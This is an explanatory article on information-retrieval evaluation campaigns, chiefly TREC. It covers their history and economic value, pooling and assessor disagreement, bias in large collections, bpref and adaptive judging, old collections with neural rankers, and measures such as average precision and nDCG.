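# Shared tasks and evaluation campaigns: comparing AI systems on common data and judging rules

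## What a shared task is and how evaluation campaigns began

A shared task is a problem that organisers set for many research groups at once. The data, rules and scoring procedure are the same for every group, so a difference in score may well reflect a difference between the systems. An evaluation campaign is a recurring series of shared tasks under one organising body. The best-known campaign for search engines is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has held every year since 1992. Several later campaigns copied its format.

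### The parts of a shared task

In a shared task on search, the organisers first fix a set of documents, such as news articles, scientific abstracts, web pages or recordings of speech. They then write topics, which are statements of what a searcher wants to find. In one topic from the early years of TREC, titled "Airbus Subsidies", the searcher wants documents about government assistance to Airbus, or about a trade dispute with an American aircraft maker over such subsidies. Each group then converts the topic, by hand or by program, into a query that its own software can take. Voorhees and Harman explain in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)* that topic and query are kept apart so that groups can build queries in very different ways and the topic has room for a clear statement of what makes a document relevant.

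Each group runs its system on every topic and returns a ranked list of documents for each. The full set of lists is called a run. Assessors then read documents and decide whether each one answers the topic, a decision called a relevance judgment. The documents, topics and judgments together make up a test collection. A measure uses the judgments to give each run a numerical score, and the groups discuss what they tried at a closing workshop. Tasks outside search have the same structure, but something else replaces the assessors. If a program must extract facts from messages, it might be an answer key, and if the program must predict customers' next purchases, it might be a sales record.

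The workshop is valuable because participants can learn why a method failed, which a table of scores doesn't show. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports an interview with a representative of a search firm who had avoided several lines of research because other groups at TREC had already found them unpromising.

Most scores in search derive from two quantities. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents in the collection that the system managed to retrieve. In symbols:

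precision = |relevant ∩ retrieved| / |retrieved|

recall = |relevant ∩ retrieved| / |relevant|

Suppose the collection holds 20 documents relevant to the Airbus topic. A system that returns ten documents, six of them relevant, has a precision of 6/10 = 0.6 and a recall of 6/20 = 0.3. If it returns a hundred documents and 15 are relevant, recall rises to 0.75 and precision drops to 0.15. A longer list usually raises recall and lowers precision in this way, because it includes more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. With a ranked list, somebody also has to decide how many documents count as retrieved, and a common choice is the first ten. Recall is also hard to measure exactly, because it depends on the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, which nobody knows for certain without reading all of it.

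This kind of test leaves out the user. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, defends the simplification by arguing that ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones is necessary, though not sufficient, for helping people find information.

### Cranfield, and the trouble with private tests

Early attempts to compare search methods had no shared rules for judging results. In the 1950s an American team compared two indexing systems on the holdings of the Armed Forces Technical Information Agency and let experts in each system judge the results. The two groups never agreed on which documents were relevant. Each rejected more than 30 per cent of the results as wrong, and the organisers cancelled further tests.

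In 1957 Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, began a more careful comparison of four indexing systems. People still searched with index cards rather than computers. According to Rowe and colleagues, three indexers for each system indexed each of 100 aeronautics documents five times, spending between 2 and 16 minutes each time, which gave 6,000 indexed items. Outside experts then wrote 400 queries, each based on one of the documents, and the indexers tried to find the right items. The four systems hardly differed, with recall ranging from 74 to 82 per cent. Most of the failures came from human mistakes in indexing and searching.

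Critics objected that the test counted a search as successful only if it found the one document that had prompted the query. An engineer who wants to read about landing gear would be content with any of several papers, yet the test scored all but one of them as a miss. Critics also suspected that the test measured the experts' skill at translating requests as much as the systems themselves. Cleverdon's second series of experiments, in the 1960s, addressed both complaints by using requests in ordinary language and having third parties judge whether the retrieved documents were relevant. The resulting collection had 1,400 documents and 225 requests. According to Soboroff, in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, its purpose was to find the best way to index the articles by comparing several fixed vocabularies with the plain words of the abstracts. The plain words did about as well as the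 fixed vocabularies. Librarians and researchers argued over that finding for years, and the method remained in use after the argument ended.

Other groups took it up, notably Gerard Salton's at Cornell University, whose SMART system ranked documents by statistical analysis of their words. By 1990, though, many researchers were dissatisfied. Some groups used the same collections, but Voorhees recalls no concerted effort to use the same data and measures, or to compare results across systems. Readers could not tell which of two papers reported the larger gain, or whether combining the two methods would combine their gains.

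The collections were also too small. The largest one in common use held about 12,000 documents, and operators of commercial search services did not believe that success on it would carry over to their own far larger collections. Rowe and colleagues report that in the late 1980s Salton lobbied the managers of DIALOG, one of the first online search companies, to adopt his techniques. The managers were reluctant because nobody had evaluated the techniques on large collections and the benefit might not justify the cost of installing them.

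In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a much larger "ideal" test collection, but they did not find the money to build it. A few academics had access to big private collections, such as one from the legal publisher Westlaw, but outsiders could not get the data to check the results. According to Soboroff, the stagnation also happened because obtaining, labelling and processing documents cost too much for any one team, and each team reinvented the process.

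### TREC

In 1991, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked NIST to build a collection of around a million documents for its text-processing programme, TIPSTER. Donna Harman led the work at NIST and delivered about 750,000 documents, or two gigabytes of text. This was roughly sixty times the size of the largest collection then in common use. She also proposed that DARPA release the collection to everyone and pay for a workshop where research groups could compare their systems on it. DARPA agreed, and the first TREC took place in 1992.

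The collection was large enough to answer the commercial sceptics. Open entry mattered as much, since any group could take part, and groups that didn't could still get the data afterwards. In slides on challenge problems, NIST says the test collections and scoring software reach well beyond the participants. NIST also covered costs that individual teams could not afford, and it had no search engine to sell. Rowe and colleagues concluded from their interviews that a private organisation probably could not have arranged such a workshop, because part of the workshop's attraction was having an unbiased third party in charge. NIST told entrants not to advertise themselves as the best at TREC.

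Every group that submitted a run also helped to choose which documents the assessors would judge. Judging all 750,000 documents for each of the 50 topics would have taken 37.5 million decisions, so the assessors read only the documents that the entrants' systems had ranked near the top, a procedure known as pooling.

The first two TREC conferences had two tasks. In the ad hoc task, systems searched a fixed set of documents for new topics, as a researcher might search a familiar library to answer a new question. The routing task kept the topics fixed and supplied new documents, as in a news-clipping service. Twenty-five groups took part in TREC-1. The number rose each year, to 31, 33, 36, 38, 51 and then 56 at TREC-7 in 1998. The TREC-7 groups came from 16 countries and included 32 companies. Participation peaked at 117 groups in 2005.

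Each TREC cycle takes a year. Researchers propose tracks, as TREC calls its separate tasks, at the November workshop. In December the programme committee chooses among them and issues a call for participation, and groups that intend to enter say so by February. Meanwhile, each track's leaders find or create the documents and work with NIST to settle the topics and scoring method. The documents go out around March and the topics in May or June. Groups have months to index the collection, but only six to eight weeks after seeing the topics to return their runs, usually in August. Rowe and colleagues note that this leaves very little time to change a system, so entrants must prepare beforehand.

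Assessors then read and judge the documents. For many tracks, NIST hired former intelligence analysts to do this. When a subject needed specialists, the track leaders had to find them, and Bill Hersh, one of the leaders of the genomics track, won a National Science Foundation grant to pay them. The groups receive their scores in early autumn and meet in November for about two days on the NIST campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to discuss what worked and what did not. The topics and judgments become public some months later, so anyone can score a new system on the old test without hiring assessors.

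Since the test changes every year, a rise in scores from one TREC to the next does not establish that search is getting better. To measure progress, the SMART group at Cornell kept an unchanged copy of each system it had entered and ran every copy on every year's ad hoc test. The 1998 version scored markedly higher than the 1992 version on all seven tests that Voorhees and Harman report, and effectiveness about doubled overall. A search that put three relevant documents in the top ten in 1992 would probably put six there in 1998. The later versions had an advantage on the older tests because their developers could study the published judgments, but this does not explain the result on the 1998 test, whose topics were new to everybody. The experiment covers only one system, but SMART's results followed the same trend as those of other strong entrants.

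### Other campaigns

The Message Understanding Conferences, which began slightly before TREC, contributed the practice of testing unchanged systems on unseen data. A US Navy research centre started them in 1988, with DARPA's money, to evaluate programs that extract facts from military messages. Groups developed their systems on sample messages. Shortly before the conference they received new messages, which they had to process without changing their systems, and the organisers compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand.

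NTCIR, a Japanese campaign, has held workshops since 1999. It brought large-scale testing to East Asian languages, mainly Japanese and Chinese, and added tasks such as summarising text. CLEF began as a TREC track on searching in one language for documents in another. European volunteers who had helped run the track launched it as a separate campaign in 2000, adding more languages and later images and medical records.

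The KDD Cup, held annually since 1997 with the main data mining conference, moved the format from search to prediction. Entrants in the first contest predicted which people were most likely to donate to a charity. The charity's own records contained the answer, so no assessor was needed.

The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict Netflix customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than the company's own software. Netflix measured accuracy on ratings that it kept hidden.

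Kaggle, founded in 2010, turned contests into a service. A company or laboratory provides the data and a prize, and the website supplies the entrants, scores their submissions and publishes a ranking based on part of the test set.

### What TREC was worth

The SMART experiment is good evidence that search improved during TREC's first years, but it is harder to tell whether TREC caused the improvement. NIST paid the research institute RTI International to estimate the monetary value of TREC's contribution. Rowe and colleagues, who carried out the study, considered asking researchers what they would have spent if TREC had not existed, but their interviewees could not say. Many, particularly in companies, thought they would have done other research instead.

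So the team borrowed contingent valuation, a technique environmental economists use to price things that nobody sells, such as clean air. A web survey asked respondents whether TREC's resources had contributed at least a certain sum to their organisation's work. The sum went up after a yes and down after a no until the answer changed. For each year of use, the opening sum was the fee for joining a data consortium plus half the cost of the organisation's search researchers (about $146,000 each). The survey would first have asked a hypothetical university group with ten researchers and five years of use whether TREC had been worth at least $3.76 million to them. After a no, the sum would have dropped to $1.93 million.

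The survey drew 404 responses, and the team used the 93 from people at American organisations. These respondents valued TREC at $105 million over the years 1991 to 2009. The team then scaled this up to include organisations that had not answered, in proportion to their research spending, and reached $153 million. TREC cost about $30 million. After discounting at 7 per cent a year, each dollar spent on TREC had returned $3.35 by the lower estimate and $5.07 by the higher.

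These numbers are estimates by satisfied users, not measurements of TREC's effect. The team recruited respondents through TREC's own mailing list and that of the main professional society for search research, and conceded that the sample was somewhat biased towards people who had benefited. Opening bids are known to influence the final answer in surveys of this type, and here the bids rose with the size of the research staff. The comparison also assumes that no similar programme would ever have started without TREC, although the team thought another agency might eventually have created one. If that had happened in 1997, say, TREC would deserve credit only for a five-year head start. Still, costs were low enough that the programme would have roughly paid for itself even if respondents had overstated its value threefold. The conclusion that TREC was worth its money therefore seems safe, though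 the exact ratio does not.

The study also produced a more famous but less reliable estimate, that without TREC American internet users would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. The team calculated this from respondents' guesses that web search had become 215 per cent faster to use between 1999 and 2009 and that TREC was responsible for 32 per cent of the gain, a share no survey respondent can observe. Rowe and colleagues urged caution about the estimate and left it out of their totals. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on retrieval, but he told them that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies.

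### Do common tasks narrow research?

An old worry about evaluation campaigns is that their success draws researchers away from new problems. Once a standard test exists, a small gain on it is easier to publish than work on a new problem, students choose topics that already have data, and a method whose strengths the test does not measure looks like a failure. Campaign data does attract researchers: of the 93 American respondents to the RTI survey, 70 had published papers that used TREC collections.

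Voorhees and Harman, two of TREC's organisers, reply that TREC focuses research on a particular problem but "actively encourages participants to do their own experiments" within it, and that these experiments broaden the research. TREC's tracks extended the research further, to speech, video, genomics, legal records and spam, often at the suggestion of outside researchers. By 2000 TREC had closed both of its original tasks. Researchers also used the data in ways that NIST had not planned. Of the 93 respondents, 44 had worked with TREC collections on tasks that TREC never studied.

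This variety of tracks answers the criticism that everyone works on one thing, but it does less to limit the influence of whoever writes the task. Voorhees observes that the first running of a track often defines what the problem really is, which is helpful if the definition is good and hard to undo if it is not. Adding tracks can also spread participants too thinly. When absolute scores on the ad hoc task declined in the late 1990s, Voorhees and Harman blamed mainly harder and more realistic topics, but thought the growing number of tracks might also have diluted the groups' effort. A campaign with thirty tasks and two entrants in each would not narrow anyone's research, but it would allow few comparisons between systems.

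### Entrants who play fair

All of this depends on entrants trying to win without gaming the test. At TREC, that was a reasonable assumption. NIST (2011) described the research there as precompetitive, with results shared openly. The reward for a good run was standing among colleagues, who would be at the November meeting to ask how it was achieved.

The procedures rely on this good faith. Groups run their software on their own machines and have the topics for weeks. TREC distinguishes automatic runs, in which a program derives every query from the topic, from manual runs, in which a person may read some of the results and reword the query. A group that reported a manual run as automatic would be hard to catch. The organizers of the Message Understanding Conferences likewise had to trust that nobody adjusted a system after the test messages arrived. The judgments also depend on honest entries,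 because a group that filled the top of its lists with junk would waste the assessors' time.

The design also assumes that the systems have no stake in the result, which hardly needed stating in 1992. A search engine of that period scored each document, largely by the words it contained, and sorted the list by score. It had no goal that a good evaluation result would advance, and it returned the same ranking whether the list went to a NIST assessor or a librarian helping a customer.

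## Choosing what to judge: pooling and human assessors

NIST built its last ad hoc collection in 1999, for the eighth conference (TREC-8). One assessor spending thirty seconds on each decision would have needed about 110 years of full-time work to judge the collection's roughly 528,000 documents for each of the 50 topics. NIST's assessors made 86,830 decisions instead, so any conclusion drawn from the collection depends on which documents they judged.

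### Pooling

Pooling goes back to Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen's 1975 proposal for an "ideal" collection, and TREC was the first campaign to use it. For each topic, the organisers and assessors follow four steps:

1. The organisers take the top k documents from each of a chosen set of runs. The number k is the pool depth.
2. They merge these lists and delete the duplicates. What remains is the pool.
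3. An assessor judges every document in the pool.
4. Everyone who later uses the collection counts all documents outside the pool as not relevant.

The assessor does not know which system retrieved a document or how highly the system ranked it. At TREC-8, NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of the 129 runs. Without overlap, each pool would have held 7,100 documents, but different systems often retrieve the same ones, so the average was about 1,740. The assessors read only a third of one per cent of the collection for each topic.

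The fourth step is a guess that documents outside the pool are not relevant. If dozens of good and varied systems all leave a document out of their top hundred, it probably does not answer the topic, but the guess can be wrong. Suppose the organisers pool two runs, A and B, to a depth of four. The pool consists of documents D1 to D6, and the assessor finds D1, D2 and D5 relevant. A year later somebody builds system C, which ranks D9 first. D9 is also relevant, but nobody judged it because neither A nor B had it in the top four.

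| System | Top four documents | Precision from the published judgments | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | D2, D5, D6, D3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | D9, D2, D1, D6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

C is the best of the three, but the published judgments produce a tie. On a measure that gives extra credit for relevant documents near the top, C would come last because the document it ranks first appears to be irrelevant. If C's developers had entered the original campaign, D9 would have been in the pool. The missing judgment also distorts recall. Run A appears to have found two of three relevant documents, a recall of 0.67, but at least four exist, so its true recall is at most 0.5.

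### Comparing two rankings

To find out whether such gaps matter in practice, researchers score the same runs with two sets of judgments and check how far the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose one set of judgments ranks four systems in the order W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, Y, X, Z. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of systems and disagree only on X and Y, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly opposite ones −1.

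A single swap lowers tau much less in a longer list. Forty systems form 780 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau only to 0.997. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, also warn that systems with almost equal scores can trade places for no meaningful reason, which makes two rankings look less alike than they are.

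Tau can also be high when one system's rank changes a lot. TREC-COVID, a 2020 campaign on searching the research literature about the pandemic, ran in several rounds with new judgments each time. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, compared the first-round ranking with one that also used the second round's judgments. For precision in the top five documents, tau was 0.945, yet one of the 143 runs moved 33 places. She therefore looks at the largest fall of any single run as well as tau.

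### Testing whether newcomers get a fair score

The direct way to test a pooled collection is to judge many more documents, which is expensive. In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) examined the early TREC collections with a method that needed no new judgments. To see how each pooled run would have scored if it had not contributed to the pool, he deleted the relevant documents that only that run had supplied, scored the run again and compared the two scores.

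The scores hardly changed in Zobel's test. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) gives his average differences as 0.5 per cent for TREC-5 and 2.2 per cent for TREC-3. Changing the assessor or the topics can shift scores by as much, so a system that had not contributed to the pools could expect a nearly fair result. When Zobel cut the pools to smaller depths, the quality of the collections dropped substantially at a depth of 10 but not at 50.

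He found, however, that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, particularly for topics that already had many. Recall figures from these collections are therefore too high. The ranking of systems still held because the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, according to Voorhees's summary of his results in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*.

NIST later made the test stricter. Because runs from one group are often near copies of each other, the newer version deletes every relevant document that only that group found. The average difference was 0.8 per cent for TREC-8, but 6.3 and 8.0 per cent for two collections for searching across languages. Buckley and colleagues attribute the problems of such collections to low participation in some of the languages.

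The test is unreliable when all the pooled runs work in much the same way. Each run's finds then also appear in the others' lists, so deleting one group's contribution changes almost nothing, even if all the groups missed the same relevant documents. Manual runs help because people find documents that programs rank low. At TREC-8, manual runs supplied most of the relevant documents that only one group had found. The NTCIR organisers valued such runs enough to do their own manual searches when they built their first collections.

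### When assessors disagree

TREC normally assigns one assessor to each topic, so the judgments record one person's opinion. Critics of test collections have long objected that another person would have judged differently. Voorhees tested this on 48 topics from TREC-4 by obtaining judgments from two more assessors for each topic. They received up to 200 documents that the first assessor had judged relevant and 200 that the first had rejected.

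The assessors did disagree. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists the agreement in her study as 0.36, where 1 means complete agreement. Two older studies had found 0.30 and 0.49.

Voorhees then tested whether the disagreement changed the ranking of systems. With three assessors for each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²², possible sets of judgments, and none is more correct than another. She ranked the TREC-4 runs using different sets. She also tried two other rules, counting a document as relevant if any assessor accepted it, or only if all three did. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89, so about one pair of systems in eighteen changed order. The result held for other topics, other measures and other kinds of assessor.

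The ranking of systems can stay stable even when assessors disagree, because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, a lenient one raises it, and disagreements over single documents partly cancel out across many topics. The scores themselves are not stable, and Voorhees considers it invalid to compare a score from TREC-7 directly with one from TREC-8.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a newer kind of collection, from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. The track used 43 queries from the Bing search engine to test neural rankers, which learn from large amounts of text how well a document matches a query. The documents were passages of about 30 words, which assessors graded on four levels, and the queries came with no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers judged the passages again, with two researchers assigned to each query.

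Agreement fell to 0.15, partly because four grades leave more room to differ than two, and partly because descriptions were missing. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", one annotator rejected most passages that gave no travel details, while the other accepted passages that only placed the airport near Paris. Still, tau was 0.897, almost exactly what Voorhees found with news articles in the 1990s.

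Some individual systems did lose places, chiefly rankers that used large language models or had learned from their output. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of choosing models by their scores on this one test have fitted the models to the original assessors' opinions. Their evidence is suggestive at best. The rankers based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fell mainly when they reordered a weak initial list, which suggests that they are sensitive to input order instead.

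Parry and colleagues also treated the new annotators as if they were a search system and scored their combined ranking against the original judgments. The ranking scored about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best programs already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A program that scored well above 0.81 would be matching the first assessor's preferences more closely than other people can, which need not make it better at search. They conclude that a test collection can stop being useful over time.

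### When collections outgrow their pools

Zobel's reassuring results came from collections of about half a million documents. In 2005 NIST combined 50 old topics with the new AQUAINT collection of about 1.03 million news stories, and pooled 50 runs to a depth of 55. The runs were unusually varied and many involved human help, so the organisers expected a good collection.

A run from Sabir Research, a small search company, exposed the problem. Sabir had built its queries automatically from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the older collection's known relevant documents, while other systems relied more on the wording of the topic. The run added 2,750 documents to the pools, including about 405 relevant ones that no other run had contributed. Without those 405 in the judgments, the run's mean average precision, a 0-to-1 summary of how early a run ranks relevant documents, would have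 dropped from 0.266 to 0.202. The run scored only slightly above the median.

Buckley and colleagues traced the anomaly to the words in the topic titles. For each topic, they calculated the share of relevant documents that contained each title word and averaged over the words. Suppose ten documents are relevant to "Airbus Subsidies", nine contain "Airbus" and five contain "subsidies". The figure is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Across the same 50 topics, the average was 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT, and 48 of the topics had a higher figure in AQUAINT. For the relevant documents that only Sabir found, the average was 0.530.

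Most search programs give the top ranks to documents that contain the words in the topic's title. A collection twice as large has roughly twice as many such documents. If the pool depth stays the same, they fill the pool and crowd out relevant documents that express the same thing in other words. Larger collections therefore need deeper pools, but judging budgets do not grow with collection size.

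The problem was probably worse in TREC's terabyte track, which used 25 million web pages. Its pools went down to 85 or 100 documents per run, and the title-word figure for the relevant documents was about 0.89. The strict version of Zobel's test found an average difference of only 3.9 per cent for the 2005 collection, but nearly all the runs had searched for title words, and the test cannot detect a bias that the runs share. Buckley and colleagues concede that their evidence for the terabyte collections is circumstantial, since no run exposed the bias as Sabir's had. A high figure does not prove bias by itself. A small web collection from TREC-8 had a figure of 0.85, yet when they looked for missed documents they found fewer than one per topic.

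Comparisons between pooled runs remain sound in a biased collection. The bias almost always lowers the scores of other systems, because the pool missed relevant documents that they retrieve. If a new system still beats the pooled runs, its lead is real. The more serious risk is that a better method appears no better than the pooled runs, so its inventors abandon it.

### Ignoring what nobody judged

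One repair leaves the judgments as they are and changes the measure. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed bpref, which skips unjudged documents. It considers only whether the known relevant documents rank above those that an assessor rejected. If R is the number of known relevant documents, then

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

The sum covers the relevant documents that the system retrieved. For each of them, n is the number of rejected documents ranked above it, capped at R.

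In the earlier example, R is 3. For system C, bpref ignores D9 because it is unjudged. D2 and D1 have no rejected document above them, so each contributes 1, and D5 contributes nothing because C did not retrieve it. Dividing the total by R gives C a bpref of 2/3, or 0.67, the same as A and B. If C had ranked the rejected document D6 first, D2 and D1 would have contributed 2/3 each and bpref would have been 0.44.

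So bpref stops C from coming last, but C still gets no credit for D9. Bpref also assumes that the known relevant documents are a fair sample of all the relevant documents. If a pool contains too many documents with title words, systems that rank those documents first get inflated bpref scores. On the terabyte collections, bpref and mean average precision ranked the systems almost identically. Two measures that use the same biased judgments can easily agree, so this result was less reassuring than the organisers first thought. Bpref values are also hard to compare between collections, because they drift away from average precision as judgments become sparser, according to *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments*.

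### Choosing documents as the judging proceeds

Another remedy is to judge the same number of documents but choose them better. A fixed pool treats all runs alike, although some find far more relevant documents than others. Bandit methods, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), use the judgments made so far to decide which run to take the next document from. A gambler facing a row of machines wants to play the one that pays best, but must try the others to learn which it is. Here each run is a machine, and a relevant document is a payout.

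Move-to-front is a simple method for choosing which documents to judge. All runs start with the same priority. The assessor judges the highest-ranked unjudged document from the run with the highest priority. If the document is relevant, the run gets top priority, and if not, its priority falls. Buckley and colleagues calculated that, with the number of judgments needed for a pool of depth 50, this method would find 79 per cent of the relevant documents in the official pool while the assessors read only 48 per cent of the irrelevant ones. They estimated that the budget for an ordinary pool of depth 100 could then reach a depth of about 200. This saving is not enough to remove the bias from very large collections.

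TREC's Common Core track built a new collection this way in 2017, using a greedier rule called MaxMean that favours the run with the best expected yield. In 2018 it switched to move-to-front. Voorhees reports that the 2017 collection was less reusable than hoped, because the assessors had made too few judgments.

Further experiments found that MaxMean could also distort the rankings of even the runs that had taken part, depending on the measure. Researchers built two sets of about 300 judgments per topic, one with MaxMean and one by random sampling from different ranges of ranks, and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full judgments. For precision in the top ten, the random sample gave a tau of 0.999 and no run fell more than one place, while MaxMean gave 0.937 and one run fell eleven places. For mean average precision, MaxMean did slightly better than the random sample,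 0.980 against 0.961.

Topic 389 had 324 relevant documents, more than the average budget of 300 judgments per topic. One run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so MaxMean kept selecting documents from it for judging. About a third of the relevant documents in the resulting set came from that run alone, while relevant documents from other runs went unjudged and counted as not relevant. Voorhees concludes that organisers should prefer a smaller set that is fair to all systems over finding as many relevant documents as possible.

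Judging is also difficult in practice because assessors need some time to learn a topic, work at different speeds, and share one budget. Worse, nobody knows how many relevant documents a topic has until much of that budget is spent.

In 2021, the Deep Learning track used up its judging budget with many relevant documents still unjudged. In the two previous years, its assessors had judged pools of depth 10, and a program had then learned from their decisions which documents to suggest next. This method produced acceptable test collections in both years, but in 2021 the document collection was 3.7 times as large. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, reports that for 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of the judged documents were relevant. Relevant documents were so easy to find that many entrants had near-perfect scores in the top ranks, and comparisons between them became unstable.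 *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the organisers responded in 2022 with several changes, including a different way of selecting queries.

A test collection can still be good when a high share of its judged documents are relevant. For some TREC-COVID topics, almost three quarters of the judged documents were at least partly relevant, yet Voorhees calls the collection excellent by every available test. Its assessors made about 69,000 judgments on a much smaller set of articles, so for some topics they read almost one per cent of the whole collection.

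### Old collections and neural systems

Most older collections predate neural rankers, which can retrieve a relevant document even if it shares few words with the query. If neural rankers do this often, their scores on pools made from older systems are probably unfairly low.

In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) simulated the problem with the 2019 Deep Learning runs. The task of ranking whole documents had 27 neural runs and 11 traditional ones. They pooled the top ten documents from a random half of the traditional runs, used the judgments to rank the remaining systems, and compared this ranking with the official one. They repeated this with ten random splits, then did the same with pools from half of the neural runs.

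Ranking the neural runs with the traditional pools gave an average tau of 0.68 on the track's main measure, compared with 0.84 with the neural pools. For passages, the figures were 0.57 and 0.87. On a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result, the traditional pools gave a tau of about zero, so their ranking of the neural runs was no better than chance.

The comparison is not quite even, because the neural pools were larger: they drew on about 13 of 27 runs, while the traditional pools drew on five or six of 11. For passages, the neural pools also gave a more accurate ranking of the *traditional* runs that had been left out, with a tau of 0.89 against 0.79. This suggests that the traditional pools were less reliable partly because they were small, and not only because of the type of system. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs, and more varied ones,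 might have made the traditional pools more reliable.

Voorhees and colleagues tested an existing collection, TREC-8, by collecting new relevance judgments. They ran three neural models and two versions of a standard word-matching method on it. They then pooled the top 50 documents per topic from each of these runs and from 52 of the 1999 runs that NIST had never pooled. Assessors read 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found 158 relevant ones. Adding these barely changed the ranking of all 134 runs. The tau between the old and new rankings was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision in the top ten. No run had found more than 23 new relevant documents across the 50 topics.

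The neural models in this test were not strong. They had been trained on a different collection and not tuned for this one. The best of the three came 52nd, and the other two finished below the basic word-matching method. A better model might have found more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues answer that a run gets an unfair score only if it finds many such documents and ranks them above most of the known relevant ones, on many topics. They think such a run is unlikely, but only judging the entire collection could rule it out.

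TREC-8 passed because its pools were deep and included good manual runs. Neural models could not have replaced the people who produced those runs. Manual runs were the only source of 1,131 relevant documents, and when Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and pooled the neural runs instead, they recovered fewer than 100 of them.

A collection is therefore reusable only for systems that find mostly the same relevant documents as the pooled runs, whatever methods those systems use. Neural models got fair scores on TREC-8 because the 1999 entrants had already found most of the relevant documents that the models retrieved. Sabir's run used ordinary word statistics, but it would have scored unfairly low on AQUAINT if NIST had left it out of the pool.

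Recent work suggests that leaving a family of systems out of the pool changes rankings more on some datasets than on others. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) reports an experiment with six families of search models, in which a language model replaced the human assessors. For each family in turn, the researchers removed the documents that only it had found and counted the pairs of systems that changed order. There were ten such swaps on documents from TREC-COVID, eight on FiQA, a set of financial questions, and none on NQ, a set of general questions where the families had found much the same documents.

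The proposed remedy is that whenever a new system joins the comparison, assessors judge any of its documents that have not yet been judged. This removed every ranking error in the experiment, but that result was almost guaranteed because the complete judgments were also the standard for counting errors. The remedy is harder to apply with human assessors. More than twenty years after TREC-8, the original assessors were no longer available, and their replacements first had to study the old judgments to learn how the original assessors had applied each topic.

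Researchers who cannot obtain new judgments can at least count the documents that a new system retrieves and nobody has judged, which *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) calls holes. If there are few holes, the system's score is probably fair. A large number is harder to interpret, because the unjudged documents may be mostly irrelevant, as were 96 per cent of the newly judged documents in the TREC-8 experiment.

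## Turning judgments into a comparison: measures and statistical tests

Once the assessors have finished, the organisers need a measure that gives each ranked list a score, and a test of whether the difference between two scores could be due to the choice of topics.

### Average precision and nDCG

Precision in the top ten ignores order. A system with two relevant documents gets 0.2 whether they are at ranks 1 and 2 or at ranks 9 and 10. Average precision (AP) corrects this by taking the precision at every rank where a relevant document appears:

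AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k)

The sum covers each rank k that holds a relevant document, P(k) is the precision of the top k documents, and R is the number of relevant documents known for the topic. A relevant document that the system misses adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R, so average precision depends on recall as well.

Suppose a system puts relevant documents at ranks 1 and 3 and finds no others. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3. If the assessors know of two relevant documents, average precision (AP) is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. If they know of three, AP is 1.67/3 = 0.56. Averaging AP over all the topics gives mean average precision.

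The formula fits a searcher who reads down the list and stops at a relevant document, with every relevant document in the collection equally likely to be the stopping point. P(k) is then the share of the documents read that were relevant. This searcher is patient, like the lawyer in *Best Practices for Test Collection Creation and Information Retrieval System Evaluation* (Sanderson and Braschler, 2009) who is looking for earlier inventions that might invalidate a patent and will examine every document that could matter. The paper contrasts the lawyer with someone who types "BBC" and wants only the broadcaster's home page, for whom average precision over many documents means little.

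Average precision also treats every relevant document as equally good. When assessors use several grades, campaigns often prefer normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each document earns a gain g according to its grade, and a discount reduces the gain at lower ranks:

DCG = Σ g(i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible ranking)

The sum runs over the ranks i, usually down to a cut-off such as 10 or 20. A document keeps its full gain at rank 1, half of it at rank 3, a third at rank 7 and a quarter at rank 15. The measure assumes a user who starts at the top, gives less attention to each lower rank, and prefers an excellent document to a passable one. The logarithm is a convention, and real readers may lose interest faster.

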